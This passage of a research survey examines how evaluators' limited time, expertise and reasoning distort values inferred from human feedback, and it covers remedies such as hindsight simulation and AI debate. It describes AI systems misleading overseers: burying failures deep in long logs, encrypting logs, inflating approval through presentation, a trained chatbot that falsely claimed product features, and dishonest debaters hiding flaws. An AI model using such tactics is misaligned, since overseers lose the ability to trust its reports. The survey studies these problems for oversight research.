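Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate another approach with a poker game. Alice holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet instead of folding. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has a stronger one. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

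If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which explanation of her play was right. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. Even then, an observer would have to be sure that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represented that. Nobody can read an evaluator's brain in this way, so a developer has to rely on explanations, activity logs and follow-up questions.

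Evaluators' stated reasons are also behaviour, and Christiano's table already includes everything a person would say. They help only if the developer makes a further assumption, such as that people usually say what they believe. That is a mild assumption for paid evaluators with no reason to lie, and it rules out most of the strange explanations of their behaviour. For example, an evaluator who says "I approved it because it looked secure" probably values security.

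How much this helps depends on the limit:

- **Time.** A log can show that a hurried evaluator never opened the faulty file. They may have run out of time or may not care about security, but a direct question would usually settle which.
- **Expertise.** A novice's explanation often contains a specific claim that a specialist can check, such as that a password is safe because the program encrypts it. The specialist can then correct the claim and ask for a new verdict.
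- **Capacity.** People who can't follow how the parts of a plan interact may give a reason that sounds good but had little to do with their verdict. They may not be able to follow the correction either.

An evaluator's new verdict after a correction is not necessarily better than the old one, since a persuasive falsehood can also change people's minds. Preferring a person's judgement after deliberation to their first verdict is a normative assumption.

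### What a slightly wrong error model costs

Since no error model will be exactly right, it matters how much small inaccuracies in the model distort the inferred values. Most research on this concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from people's actions instead of their comparisons.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a discouraging result for actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the developer's model predicts in every situation, but whose values are so different from the inferred ones that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by adding a very narrow spike of probability at exactly the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues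 think such people are unlikely to exist.

The encouraging result is an upper limit:

expected squared error in values ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's true choice probabilities are from the model's. The constant c measures how sharply the log probability of an action curves as the assumed values change, and the proof requires c to be positive everywhere. Under this condition, halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the error.

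For comparisons, c falls with the square of the attention multiplier β, so when attention is low, small modelling mistakes cause large errors in the inferred values. Suppose evaluators pick the first of two equally good responses 52.5% of the time, and the developer's model omits this habit. The model's log odds are then off by 0.1. A developer who knows β will misjudge the difference in value between two responses by 0.1 when β is 1, but by 10 when β is 0.01.

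Hong and colleagues also tested real human behaviour, by training a model to imitate ten people playing a moon-landing game. The players often crashed because they failed to allow for gravity. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the assumed model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation. This mildly supports the optimistic view, but the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, whereas an evaluator of long documents may care about dozens of things.

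### Which errors are harmless

An incorrect model of how people's values lead to their behaviour can still recover acceptable values. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove when this happens. Suppose the model recovers acceptable values from people it describes correctly. It also does so for a person it describes incorrectly if and only if that person behaves as the model would predict for someone with equivalent values. Values can count as equivalent if, for example, they rank all policies in the same order.

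Misjudging an evaluator's β is therefore harmless, since it only rescales the inferred values. But an evaluator who falls for a confident tone behaves like one who values confidence for its own sake. Mistaking the first for the second matters, because the inferred values would then rank policies differently from the evaluator's actual values.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model of the evaluator can cause very large errors in the inferred values. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by squared distance, which doesn't track whether two sets of values favour the same choice. Suppose a sound program is valued at 0.01 and a flawed one at 0. Swapping these values reverses the preference, but the squared distance is only 0.0002. If the values are instead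 1 and 0, changing them to 100 and 0 leaves the preference the same, but the squared distance is 9,801. Skalse and Abate instead use a scale on which two reward functions are 0 apart if they rank all policies alike and 1 apart if they are exact opposites.

The two pairs of results are compatible, because the upper limit holds only for people whose behaviour changes smoothly enough with their values. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often real people meet this condition. For evaluators who barely notice a difference in quality, c is close to zero and the upper limit offers little protection.

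### When mistakes reveal more than good judgement

A mistake that the developer understands can be better evidence of someone's values than a correct choice. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found this in simulations, including one of a driver merging into traffic. The driver had one of four sets of preferences, which differed in how much speed mattered. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, but those who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

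The learner had correct information about how far ahead each driver planned. It typically gave the true preferences a probability of about 25% after observing the far-sighted drivers, which is no better than guessing among four possibilities, and about 50% after observing the short-sighted drivers.

Code review could work the same way. Suppose a program has a security hole but is faster than a secure alternative, and the evaluator values the extra speed at 1. An evaluator who sees the hole and makes no random errors will reject the program whether they put the hole's cost at 5 or 50. An evaluator who wrongly thinks there is only a 10% chance of a hole expects a cost of 0.5 or 5, so they accept the program in the first case and reject it in the second. Because of this false belief, their choice shows how much they care about security.

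This works only if the developer knows about the false belief. A developer who thought the evaluator had seen the hole would infer from an acceptance that the evaluator gives security holes a penalty of less than 1, when the penalty is 5. In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational was sometimes worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess.

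An approximate model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. Learners even did better with the wrong model of short-sightedness than with none. A developer who knows that hurried evaluators read from the top might therefore learn a good deal about their values without knowing exactly where they stop reading. But each simulated person had a single, consistent bias. A real evaluator may skim one document, misunderstand the next and lose track of the third.

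## Where the comparison with partial observability breaks down

A belief model can predict the same verdict for an evaluator who misses a false step in a proof and for one who never received the page containing that step. But their verdicts may well differ if conditions change, for example if both evaluators get another hour, a longer document or four colleagues. Advice based on a theory of missing facts can therefore be wrong for people who lack time, skill or reasoning capacity.

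### Consequences that nobody has worked out

The most basic argument against the comparison has three premises:

1. Under partial observability, an ideal evaluator is uncertain only about facts that the record leaves out. They already know everything that follows from the record.
2. Whether a proof is valid follows from what is on the page.
3. Competent people read whole proofs and remain unsure, or feel sure and are wrong.

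A theory of ideal reasoning from incomplete records therefore can't represent a competent reader's doubt about a proof, because that doubt isn't about anything missing from the record.

Philosophers call the idealisation in the first premise logical omniscience. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* describes how it arises in the standard model of knowledge, in which a person knows a sentence if it is true in every possible world they haven't ruled out. A logical truth holds in all possible worlds, so in this model everyone knows it, no matter how long it is or how little time, memory or reasoning ability they have.

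Probability theory has the same requirement. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A consequence must be at least as probable as what it follows from, so an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

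Garrabrant and colleagues contrast two people who know which program a computer runs but not what it will output. One is unsure because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, and no amount of thinking will tell them how the coin landed. The other is unsure because the program calculates a distant digit of π, which they can work out by thinking alone.

Factoring shows that the effort needed to judge an answer can vary widely even when the evaluator has all the relevant information. Suppose two AI answers disagree about the smaller prime factor of 8,051. An evaluator with a pencil can find in a few minutes that 8,051 is 83 × 97, so one who can't settle the disagreement is short of time. If the number were instead a 600-digit product of two large random primes, it would still determine the answer, but no published method could find that answer on ordinary computers in any feasible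 time, so the evaluator would be limited by capacity. An ideal Bayesian would know both answers at once, so a model that assumes such an evaluator can't represent either limit.

The theory's more reassuring results also depend on omniscience. One example is the proof that an ideal Bayesian who knows the policy is not misled on average. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves something similar: a person who knows an AI assistant's policy and the rules of the environment can form calibrated beliefs about the world, even if the assistant interferes with what they see. But if the policy is a program, an evaluator with its complete source code knows the policy in the sense that the proofs require, and may still have no idea how often it hides a failure.

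The comparison works rather well in the factoring case. If no feasible effort will find the smaller prime, the evaluator can reasonably give each possible last digit (1, 3, 7 or 9) a probability of about 25%, and a day's thought won't change that. A developer can model the digit as an unseen fact and lose almost nothing. The comparison is weaker for questions that people can partly work out, because their beliefs change as they think, although the record stays the same.

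Even the example of the large number differs from partial observability in whether the evaluator can check the information supplied. If an AI system supplies the two factors, the evaluator can multiply them to check the answer without trusting the system. An evaluator who receives a missing line of a log usually can't verify it independently.

### Worlds where the mathematics is wrong

One way to keep the comparison is to drop the assumption of an ideal reasoner and allow beliefs in things that can't be true. Hintikka (1975) defended a proposal of this kind in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*. In his proposal, the worlds a person considers can include some where the laws of logic or mathematics fail.

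An evaluator checking a false proof might assign a 70% probability to a world where the proof is valid. If a valid proof is worth 2 and a false one is worth 0, the same formula as before gives the evaluator's estimate of its value, 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The definitions of overestimation and underestimation still apply, and so does the subtraction used in the main theorem.

The difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds to allow. If all of them are allowed, the model also covers an evaluator who thinks that it is raining and not raining. A realistic evaluator should miss subtle errors and catch blatant ones. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring counts an error as blatant if a person could expose it with one step of ordinary logic. He proves that if every world leaves no sentence undecided, any collection that includes impossible worlds must include blatantly impossible ones.

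This result holds because a disproof leads from a subtle falsehood to an open contradiction in small steps. If every line of the disproof holds in a world where the falsehood is true, that world contains the contradiction. Otherwise, some line is the first to fail there even though everything it follows from holds, which is a one-step error. An evaluator who rules out every world with a blatant error therefore rules out every impossible world and is omniscient again.

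Real readers don't have an opinion about every line, so a natural fix is to allow worlds that leave some sentences undecided. In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper criticise existing models with impossible worlds and propose a dynamic one for people who are competent but not omniscient.

Assigning probabilities to impossible worlds creates another problem. Elliott (2019), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, shows that, under weak assumptions, nobody could express most of the propositions such a model can construct, yet the model implies that people have attitudes towards them. This matters less to a developer, who needs only a few probabilities, than to a philosopher who wants a theory of belief. The number of worlds is a more practical concern. If each step of a 40-step proof could be valid or invalid, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations,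 and only one of them is possible.

Lang and Forré's feature beliefs avoid the trillion combinations, but their definition does not restrict which mistakes an evaluator makes. The model can represent the mistakes but does not predict them, so a developer has to discover them by measurement.

In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed a different repair, in which a person's probabilities need to respect only the logical relations that the person has established. A reader who hasn't noticed that line 12 of a proof contradicts line 3 may be 90% sure of both, and has to revise only after noticing. This fits evaluators well, and it explains how extra time can change a verdict without adding any facts. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it doesn't determine what the probabilities should be before the discovery. A developer would also have to know which implications each evaluator had noticed before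 giving a verdict.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose logical induction to fill that gap. They treat probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 60% means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 60 cents. Suppose the reasoner gives 60% to the claim that a program outputs 0 and 60% to the claim that it outputs 1. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most $1, since at most one of the claims can be true. If the reasoner keeps making this mistake about new programs forever, the trader's profit grows without limit.

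A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trading strategy can exploit in this way while risking only a limited loss. A strategy is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this condition. It learns to price rival claims consistently before it can determine which are true. For example, if it has no quick way to predict the digits of π, it eventually assigns about a 10% chance to each possible value of a distant digit.

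Logical induction is the most complete answer to the problem of omniscience, but it is of little practical use to a developer. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees concern the long run. They also prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the reasoner meets the condition, so the theory implies nothing about what a reasoner will think of a particular proof on a given day. It is also a standard for good reasoning, whereas a belief model has to describe people who approve two contradictory proofs because both are well written.

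### When a longer report makes the verdict worse

An ideal agent never makes worse decisions, on average, for having more information. I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. Suppose the agent has to choose an action a with payoff u(a), and can first learn a signal x. Then

Σ P(x) × max E[u(a) | x] ≥ max E[u(a)]

where the sum runs over the possible signals and each maximum runs over the actions. The left side is the expected payoff with the signal, and the right side is the payoff without it. The left side can't be smaller because, whatever the signal turns out to be, the agent could still take the action they would have taken without it.

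David Blackwell's 1953 theorem compares how informative two signals are. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who has the first could reproduce the second from it, perhaps by deleting parts or adding random noise, without knowing the underlying facts. Blackwell showed that this is true exactly when every ideal decision maker, whatever their goals, does at least as well with the first signal as with the second.

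Both theorems assume that reading a signal and working out what it implies take no time or effort. They also assume that an agent who would be better off without the signal can act as if it had never arrived.

That assumption fails when evaluators have limited time. An evaluator who can read only ten lines will always find the one decisive line in a ten-line report. If those ten lines are mixed with 90 others and the evaluator picks ten at random, they find it only 10% of the time. If they guess whenever they miss it, with a 50% chance of being right, their accuracy falls from 100% to 55%. The longer report is still at least as informative by Blackwell's definition, because removing the 90 extra lines would recover the short one, but the evaluator doesn't have time to work out which lines to remove.

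One can defend the comparison by counting only the lines the evaluator reads as the record. The longer report then provides a worse record, which leads to worse verdicts, as Blackwell's theorem would suggest. This is a good defense, but it changes the practical advice, because developers control what they send to evaluators and have much less control over what evaluators read. Sending more is safe when evaluators are ideal readers, but it can lead to worse verdicts when they aren't.

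The answer is also incomplete, because extra information can do harm even when the evaluator takes in all of it. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person has to choose between two options for a computer command. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary tells the person which option is better. The full manual also tells them by how much. After reading the summary, they expect the better option to be worth 4. If they follow the usual sigmoid formula with β = 1, the results are as follows:

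| | Summary | Full manual |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better option | 98% | 87% |
| Average value | 3.93 | 3.86 |

The manual lowers accuracy because it sometimes shows that the difference is only 1, and under the formula, people make more errors when differences are small. These extra errors reduce value only slightly.

The result also depends on how noisy the person's choices are. At β = 0.1, the manual gives an average value of 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because a person this noisy gains more from knowing when the stakes are high. Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their formula doesn't include the length of the text. The example shows that the theorem can fail under one standard model of human error, but not how often long documents mislead real evaluators.

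Emmons and colleagues prove that when people choose optimally, there is always a best solution in which the assistant's overall policy doesn't reduce what those people learn. This guarantee fails for noisy choosers, because for every value of β there are situations where the best assistant has to withhold something, even though neither side has any private information.

### Scrutiny that depends on the output

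*When Your AIs Deceive You* assumes a fixed observation function. Each observation depends only on the state of the environment, and the evaluator doesn't change from one comparison to the next. Lang and Forré also fix the set of observations in advance. But what a limited evaluator takes in also depends on factors such as the layout of the text, how tired they are and how much they earn for a correct verdict. A trained system can control the layout, and it gets more reward if evaluators overlook its mistakes. On this argument, a model with a fixed observation function leaves out one of the main ways that a system can mislead people.

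In the model of rational inattention, a bonus makes an evaluator read more carefully, whereas it wouldn't change what a camera records. An evaluator in this model who is right 73% of the time for a reward of 1 would be right 95% of the time for a reward of 3.

An agent can also influence the record under partial observability, which weakens the argument about layout. When the robot hand moved in front of the ball, it changed the input to the observation function while the function stayed the same. A developer can treat layout the same way by counting a tidy program and a messy one as different behaviours, each with its own judged return. The existing theory then applies without changes and predicts that RLHF will favour the tidy program if evaluators overrate it.

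This reply requires one extension to the original model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* deliberately leaves out agents that tell people directly what they have done, such as an AI asset manager who assures clients that their investments are growing. This is normal with language models, since evaluators often have to judge a model's work from the model's own description.

Fatigue is harder to accommodate because one output can affect how carefully people read the next. Suppose an evaluator can read 1,000 lines a day and has ten programs to judge. They can read all ten if each has 100 lines, but if the first has 1,000 lines, they read only that one and judge the other nine by appearance. The judged return of a program depends on what else is in the queue, so no single number describes it. A developer could make the theory apply again by treating the whole day's queue as one behaviour, but nobody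 collects comparisons between queues.

The effect could build up during training. If a policy learns that long outputs win comparisons, its outputs get longer and evaluators have less time for each. The evaluators then become less strict than they were at the start, even though their instructions have not changed. Some evidence supports both parts of this process. Annotators in the *DeepFact* pilot became less accurate after the first several claims, and reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied approved more code without comment as their workload grew.

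The two cases differ considerably in practice when an agent must log everything. Under partial observability, this requirement removes the agent's best way to hide an error, which is to discard the error message. If the evaluator reads only the beginning of the log, the agent can comply fully and still leave the message where the evaluator won't see it, such as on line 31,000.

Not every change in presentation is harmful. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a person asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, the software from the installation experiments. The assistant knows which versions will work with the other software and removes the rest from the list. Each removal on its own takes away information, but someone who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the shorter list, because every version on it will work. Even someone who doesn't know the rule will make a better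 choice. If the assistant had instead removed the versions that were inconvenient to install, it would have been concealing information, and the person couldn't tell from the list which it had done.

### Five evaluators and one blind spot

Showing the clip of the robot hand to a thousand people can't supply the missing fact, because they all depend on the same camera. Errors of attention or skill, however, may differ from person to person. If they do, a majority vote will correct many of them, and adding evaluators will help.

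The potential gain is large. Suppose five evaluators are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84%

With eleven evaluators, the figure is 92%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows.

One objection is that this describes a single camera, not partial observability in general. Five people with cameras in different places can pool their views, and the person standing to the side of the robot will see the gap. The more important objection is that people can miss the same thing even when they have different views. If a false proof fools one reader because it is fluently and confidently written, it will probably fool others for the same reason.

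In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, two evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63. Some correlation would appear even if their errors were independent, because both are often right. If half the programs are correct and evaluators are equally accurate on correct and broken ones, the expected correlation with independent errors is (2p − 1)², where p is their accuracy. An accuracy of 69%, the figure before RLHF, gives only 0.14. Evaluators with independent errors would have to be about 90% accurate to reach 0.63. The assumptions are crude, and the correlation may not carry over exactly to the programs in the main experiment, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that evaluators often made the same mistakes.

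John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a similar result in software engineering in 1986. They had 27 programmers work separately on the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would explain. Writing a program is a different task from judging one, but the result shows that separating people doesn't make their mistakes independent.

Overlapping errors can make a panel worse than one person. Suppose evaluators are right about 80% of ordinary answers but only 30% of deceptive ones, with independent errors within each kind. Everything then depends on how many answers are deceptive:

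| Deceptive answers | One evaluator | Majority of five | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 20% | 70% | 79% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% | 47% | 40% |

In the second row, the average evaluator is right 70% of the time, as in the first calculation, but a panel of five is right 79% of the time instead of 84%. A larger panel does hardly any better, because it gets nearly all the deceptive answers wrong. Once about half of the answers are deceptive, the panel of five does worse than a single evaluator.

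Policy training tends to move a system down this table, since it favours answers that evaluators approve of when they shouldn't. The reading task in the study by Wen and colleagues may have reached the bottom row, because evaluators were right only 41.5% of the time after one of the RLHF runs. If they were equally likely to be wrong about every question, the majority vote of a panel of five would have been right 34% of the time.

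Pooling evaluators' judgments therefore separates the two kinds of limit less cleanly than the argument suggests. It reduces random errors, whether they come from lapses of attention or a noisy sensor, but it does not correct errors that arise because every evaluator lacks the same fact or relies on the same misleading cue.

### Deliberation with more than one ending

When an evaluator lacks a fact, the correct verdict is usually the one they would reach if someone told them the fact. When they lack time or reasoning capacity, the standard is the verdict they would reach after careful thought. That standard fails if careful thought can lead the same person to different verdicts, depending on which considerations they encounter first or whom they talk to. The evaluator's error would then have no definite size, and possibly no definite direction.

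An ideal Bayesian who learns that a program is fast and insecure reaches the same belief whichever fact comes first. People's beliefs may depend on the order, because the first fact can affect how they weigh the second.

Suppose an evaluator hears two considerations about a piece of medical advice, one with a weight of 3 in favour and one with a weight of 4 against. The second one they hear counts for half its weight, because by then they have started to form a view. If they hear the favourable one first, the total is 3 − 2 = 1, and they approve the advice. If they hear the unfavourable one first, the total is −4 + 1.5 = −2.5, and they reject it. They have heard both considerations in either case, so more time will help only if they use it to weigh them afresh.

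Some evidence suggests that reflection doesn't always remove such effects. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2015 that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented influenced professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other academics'. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider different versions of the case did not reduce the effect. This is only weak evidence about what evaluators would think after deliberating for as long as they wanted, because the pause was short and philosophers' dilemmas are unusually hard.

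If deliberation could lead an evaluator to two different judgments, the earlier definitions give two answers. Suppose an evaluator values a response at 2, but careful thought could lead them to value it at either 1 or 3. They overestimate it by 1 relative to the first value and underestimate it by 1 relative to the second. A policy that produces more such responses might count as deceptive inflation by the first standard and as an improvement by the second.

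Many evaluation tasks avoid this problem because the correct answer does not depend on how the evaluator deliberates. An evaluator who concludes after careful thought that an invalid proof is valid is still wrong. The same applies to judging whether a program has a particular security hole. Path dependence is a problem for the standard mainly where evaluators have to weigh one good against another, or where nobody can check the result.

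Questions of value also arise when evaluators lack information. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues might learn everything about the person who received an answer and still disagree about how clearly an AI model should state its limits, because they could weigh the same facts differently. The important difference here is probably between questions of fact and questions of value, and both can arise whether the record is full or partial.

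A developer can still use the theory by treating the true return as a range. Suppose one response is worth between 3 and 5, depending on how deliberation goes, and another between 1 and 2. The first is always better, so a preference for the second is an error. If the ranges are instead 1 to 3 and 2 to 4, the ranking may depend on how deliberation goes. The developer then has no basis for calling either preference a mistake, and has to choose a procedure for deliberation or leave the comparison out.

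### Hidden, or only hard to reach

Some cases fit both descriptions. Suppose an agent leaves a complete log of 40,000 lines, and the evaluator can open any part of it. At 20 lines a minute, reading it all would take more than 33 hours. An evaluator with one hour can read 1,200 lines and, if they choose them at random, has a 3% chance of finding the line that reports a failure.

The evaluator here lacks an observation as well as time. What line 31,000 contains doesn't follow from the lines they have read, so thinking harder about those lines won't reveal it. More time would fix this by letting them read further. The theory of partial observability can handle this case by letting the record depend on time, so that it contains whatever the evaluator reads in the first hour. If the evaluator always reads from the top, this gives an ordinary observation function.

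Evaluators who choose where to look are harder to model, because what they see depends on their skill and early suspicions, neither of which appears in the log. One who searches for the word "error" may find the failure in a second, if the message contains that word. An experienced engineer will know what else to search for, so expertise also increases how much an evaluator observes.

Whether a fact is unseen or merely not worked out can depend on how much computing power the evaluator has. Suppose the agent encrypts its log so that anyone who can factor a 600-digit number can read it, and gives the evaluator both the encrypted log and the number. Strictly, nothing is missing, because the contents follow from what the evaluator has, but almost everyone would say the agent had hidden its log.

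Running a program can turn a problem of reasoning into one of observation. The code, the input and the machine determine whether the program crashes, but an evaluator who can't work out the answer by reading can run the program and see. Reasoning about the program can also show how to recover a missing observation. If the program always behaves the same way on the same input, an evaluator who never received its log can recreate the log by running the program again on that input.

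## Which limits more time, experts, AI assistance and better records can remove

Remedies can help show whether missing facts, lack of time, lack of expertise and limited reasoning capacity are different problems for an evaluator. Two limits are different if a remedy removes one but not the other. A remedy that removes both does not prove they are the same, because it may address two separate problems. A calculator, for example, helps both people who are slow at arithmetic and people who never learned it.

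| Remedy | Missing facts | Too little time | Too little expertise | Too little reasoning capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More time | Only if the facts are in unread material | Yes | Little, without retraining | No |
| Expert evaluators | No | Partly, since they work faster | Yes | No |
| Feedback after the consequences | Yes, if the facts affect the outcome | Often | If a novice can judge the outcome | If the outcome is simpler than the plan |
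| Debate and AI critiques | Only with evidence the AI can't fake | Yes | Somewhat, in experiments so far | In theory |
| Fuller logs | Yes | No, and they can make it worse | No | No |
| Tests | For how a program behaves | Yes | Partly, since somebody has to choose the tests | For the cases tested |
| Machine-checked proofs | No | For the proof | For the proof, not the statement | For the proof, not the statement |
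| Eliciting what the AI knows | In principle | In principle | In principle | In principle |

The first two rows are weak evidence because their results are nearly true by definition. A shortage of time, for instance, is defined as whatever extra time would fix. The other rows depend on how each remedy works. Neither experts nor extra time can recover an error message that the agent deleted.

### Feedback after the consequences

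Someone who rates an AI shopping assistant at the end of a chat has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant's claims influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting the rating only after the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user does next and what happens as a result.

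In their main experiment, a customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three products to choose from. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. Buying a product without the needed feature has a utility of −1, and buying nothing has a utility of 0. The utility of buying a suitable product is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable one was available for $900 gives 0.9.

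A larger language model replaced the human evaluators and supplied 10,000 training comparisons. When the larger model gave feedback at the end of the chat, the trained chatbot received a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average utility was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the feedback came after a simulated outcome instead, the rating fell to 0.41 and the utility rose to 0.18. The utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes.

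Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in one of the two ways:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in quality. It is weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because people tried only the finished chatbots and the researchers had generated the replies in advance.

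The paper also bounds how much the evaluator can still be missing after seeing N steps of the outcome. If each further step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the unseen remainder can change the difference in value between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 9 if the evaluator sees none of the future, 1.1 if they see 20 steps and 0.05 if they see 50.

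When an evaluator fails to foresee an outcome, the cause may be a missing fact or poor reasoning. The shopping experiment doesn't settle which, because the television lacked 8K resolution all along and the customer just couldn't see the table of features. For outcomes that are still in the future, the answer depends on whether an ideal reasoner could have predicted them from the record. Such a reasoner could predict that a bridge design will collapse under its stated load, so an evaluator who misses this has reasoned badly. Next month's exchange rate can't be predicted that way, so an evaluator who gets it wrong lacks a fact. Waiting to see the outcome helps in both cases, so an improvement from hindsight doesn't show which problem the evaluator had.

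Hindsight helps evaluators less when the outcome is as hard to judge as the original work. For example, nothing visible happens when a mathematician publishes an invalid proof, and a patient who recovers despite bad advice may rate the advice highly.

Simulation also adds its own errors, and a chatbot can learn to steer customers towards whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one brand never breaks down, training will favour recommending that brand. This can happen even if, as Liang and colleagues argue, the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation because nothing it tells the customer affects the simulator's model of the world.

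### Why a weak judge can settle one step

A developer can have a second AI system look for mistakes instead of waiting for consequences. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. Each system tries to win, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

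One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to 2^40, which is about 1.1 trillion. No person could check every number. Alice also has to give a count for each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. Bob points to a wrong count, Alice splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After 40 rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge has to check only 40 additions and that one number. If Alice told the truth throughout, Bob never has a false count to point to.

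Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Without a debate, a judge who only checks proposed answers can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

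Debate is therefore a natural remedy for too little time or reasoning capacity, because the judge never has to follow the whole argument. It can help with missing facts only if the debaters can produce evidence they can't fake. As Irving and colleagues point out, debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody reveals the coin. Debate can partly make up for a lack of expertise. A judge who knows no mathematics can't assess a disputed line of an advanced proof, but the debaters can in theory keep splitting the line until only simple logic remains.

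### When nobody can find the flaw

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Because real systems have limited computing power, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of which is false. The honest debater knows the argument is wrong but, like the dishonest one, can't tell which subclaim is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it had come up in practice debates.

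Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which a debater has to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent can find a false step by checking them one at a time, so arguing honestly takes a manageable amount of work, and the judge still looks at only a small part of the argument. However, the argument can be long. For a large code change, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

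The later paper *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep the argument short. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the two debate that subclaim in the same way.

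Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If neither he nor Alice can locate it, he can give low probabilities to many of the subclaims, and Alice can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with not much more computation than Alice uses.

The cost falls on sound but delicate arguments. Suppose an argument fails if any one of its 100 steps fails, and the steps are independent. If each is 99.9% likely to be right, the whole argument is 90% likely to be right. At 99% per step, that drops to 37%. The protocol requires arguments whose conclusions survive such small changes, for example a claim about a program that rests on many overlapping tests. If a true claim has no such argument, the protocol rejects it. In the terms used for partial observability, it accepts more underestimation in exchange for less overestimation. (The 2026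 version of the paper corrects an error in the definition of stability that had invalidated the original main theorem.)

These proofs also rely on the judge being right about small questions. Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win.

### Judges without the text and judges without the knowledge

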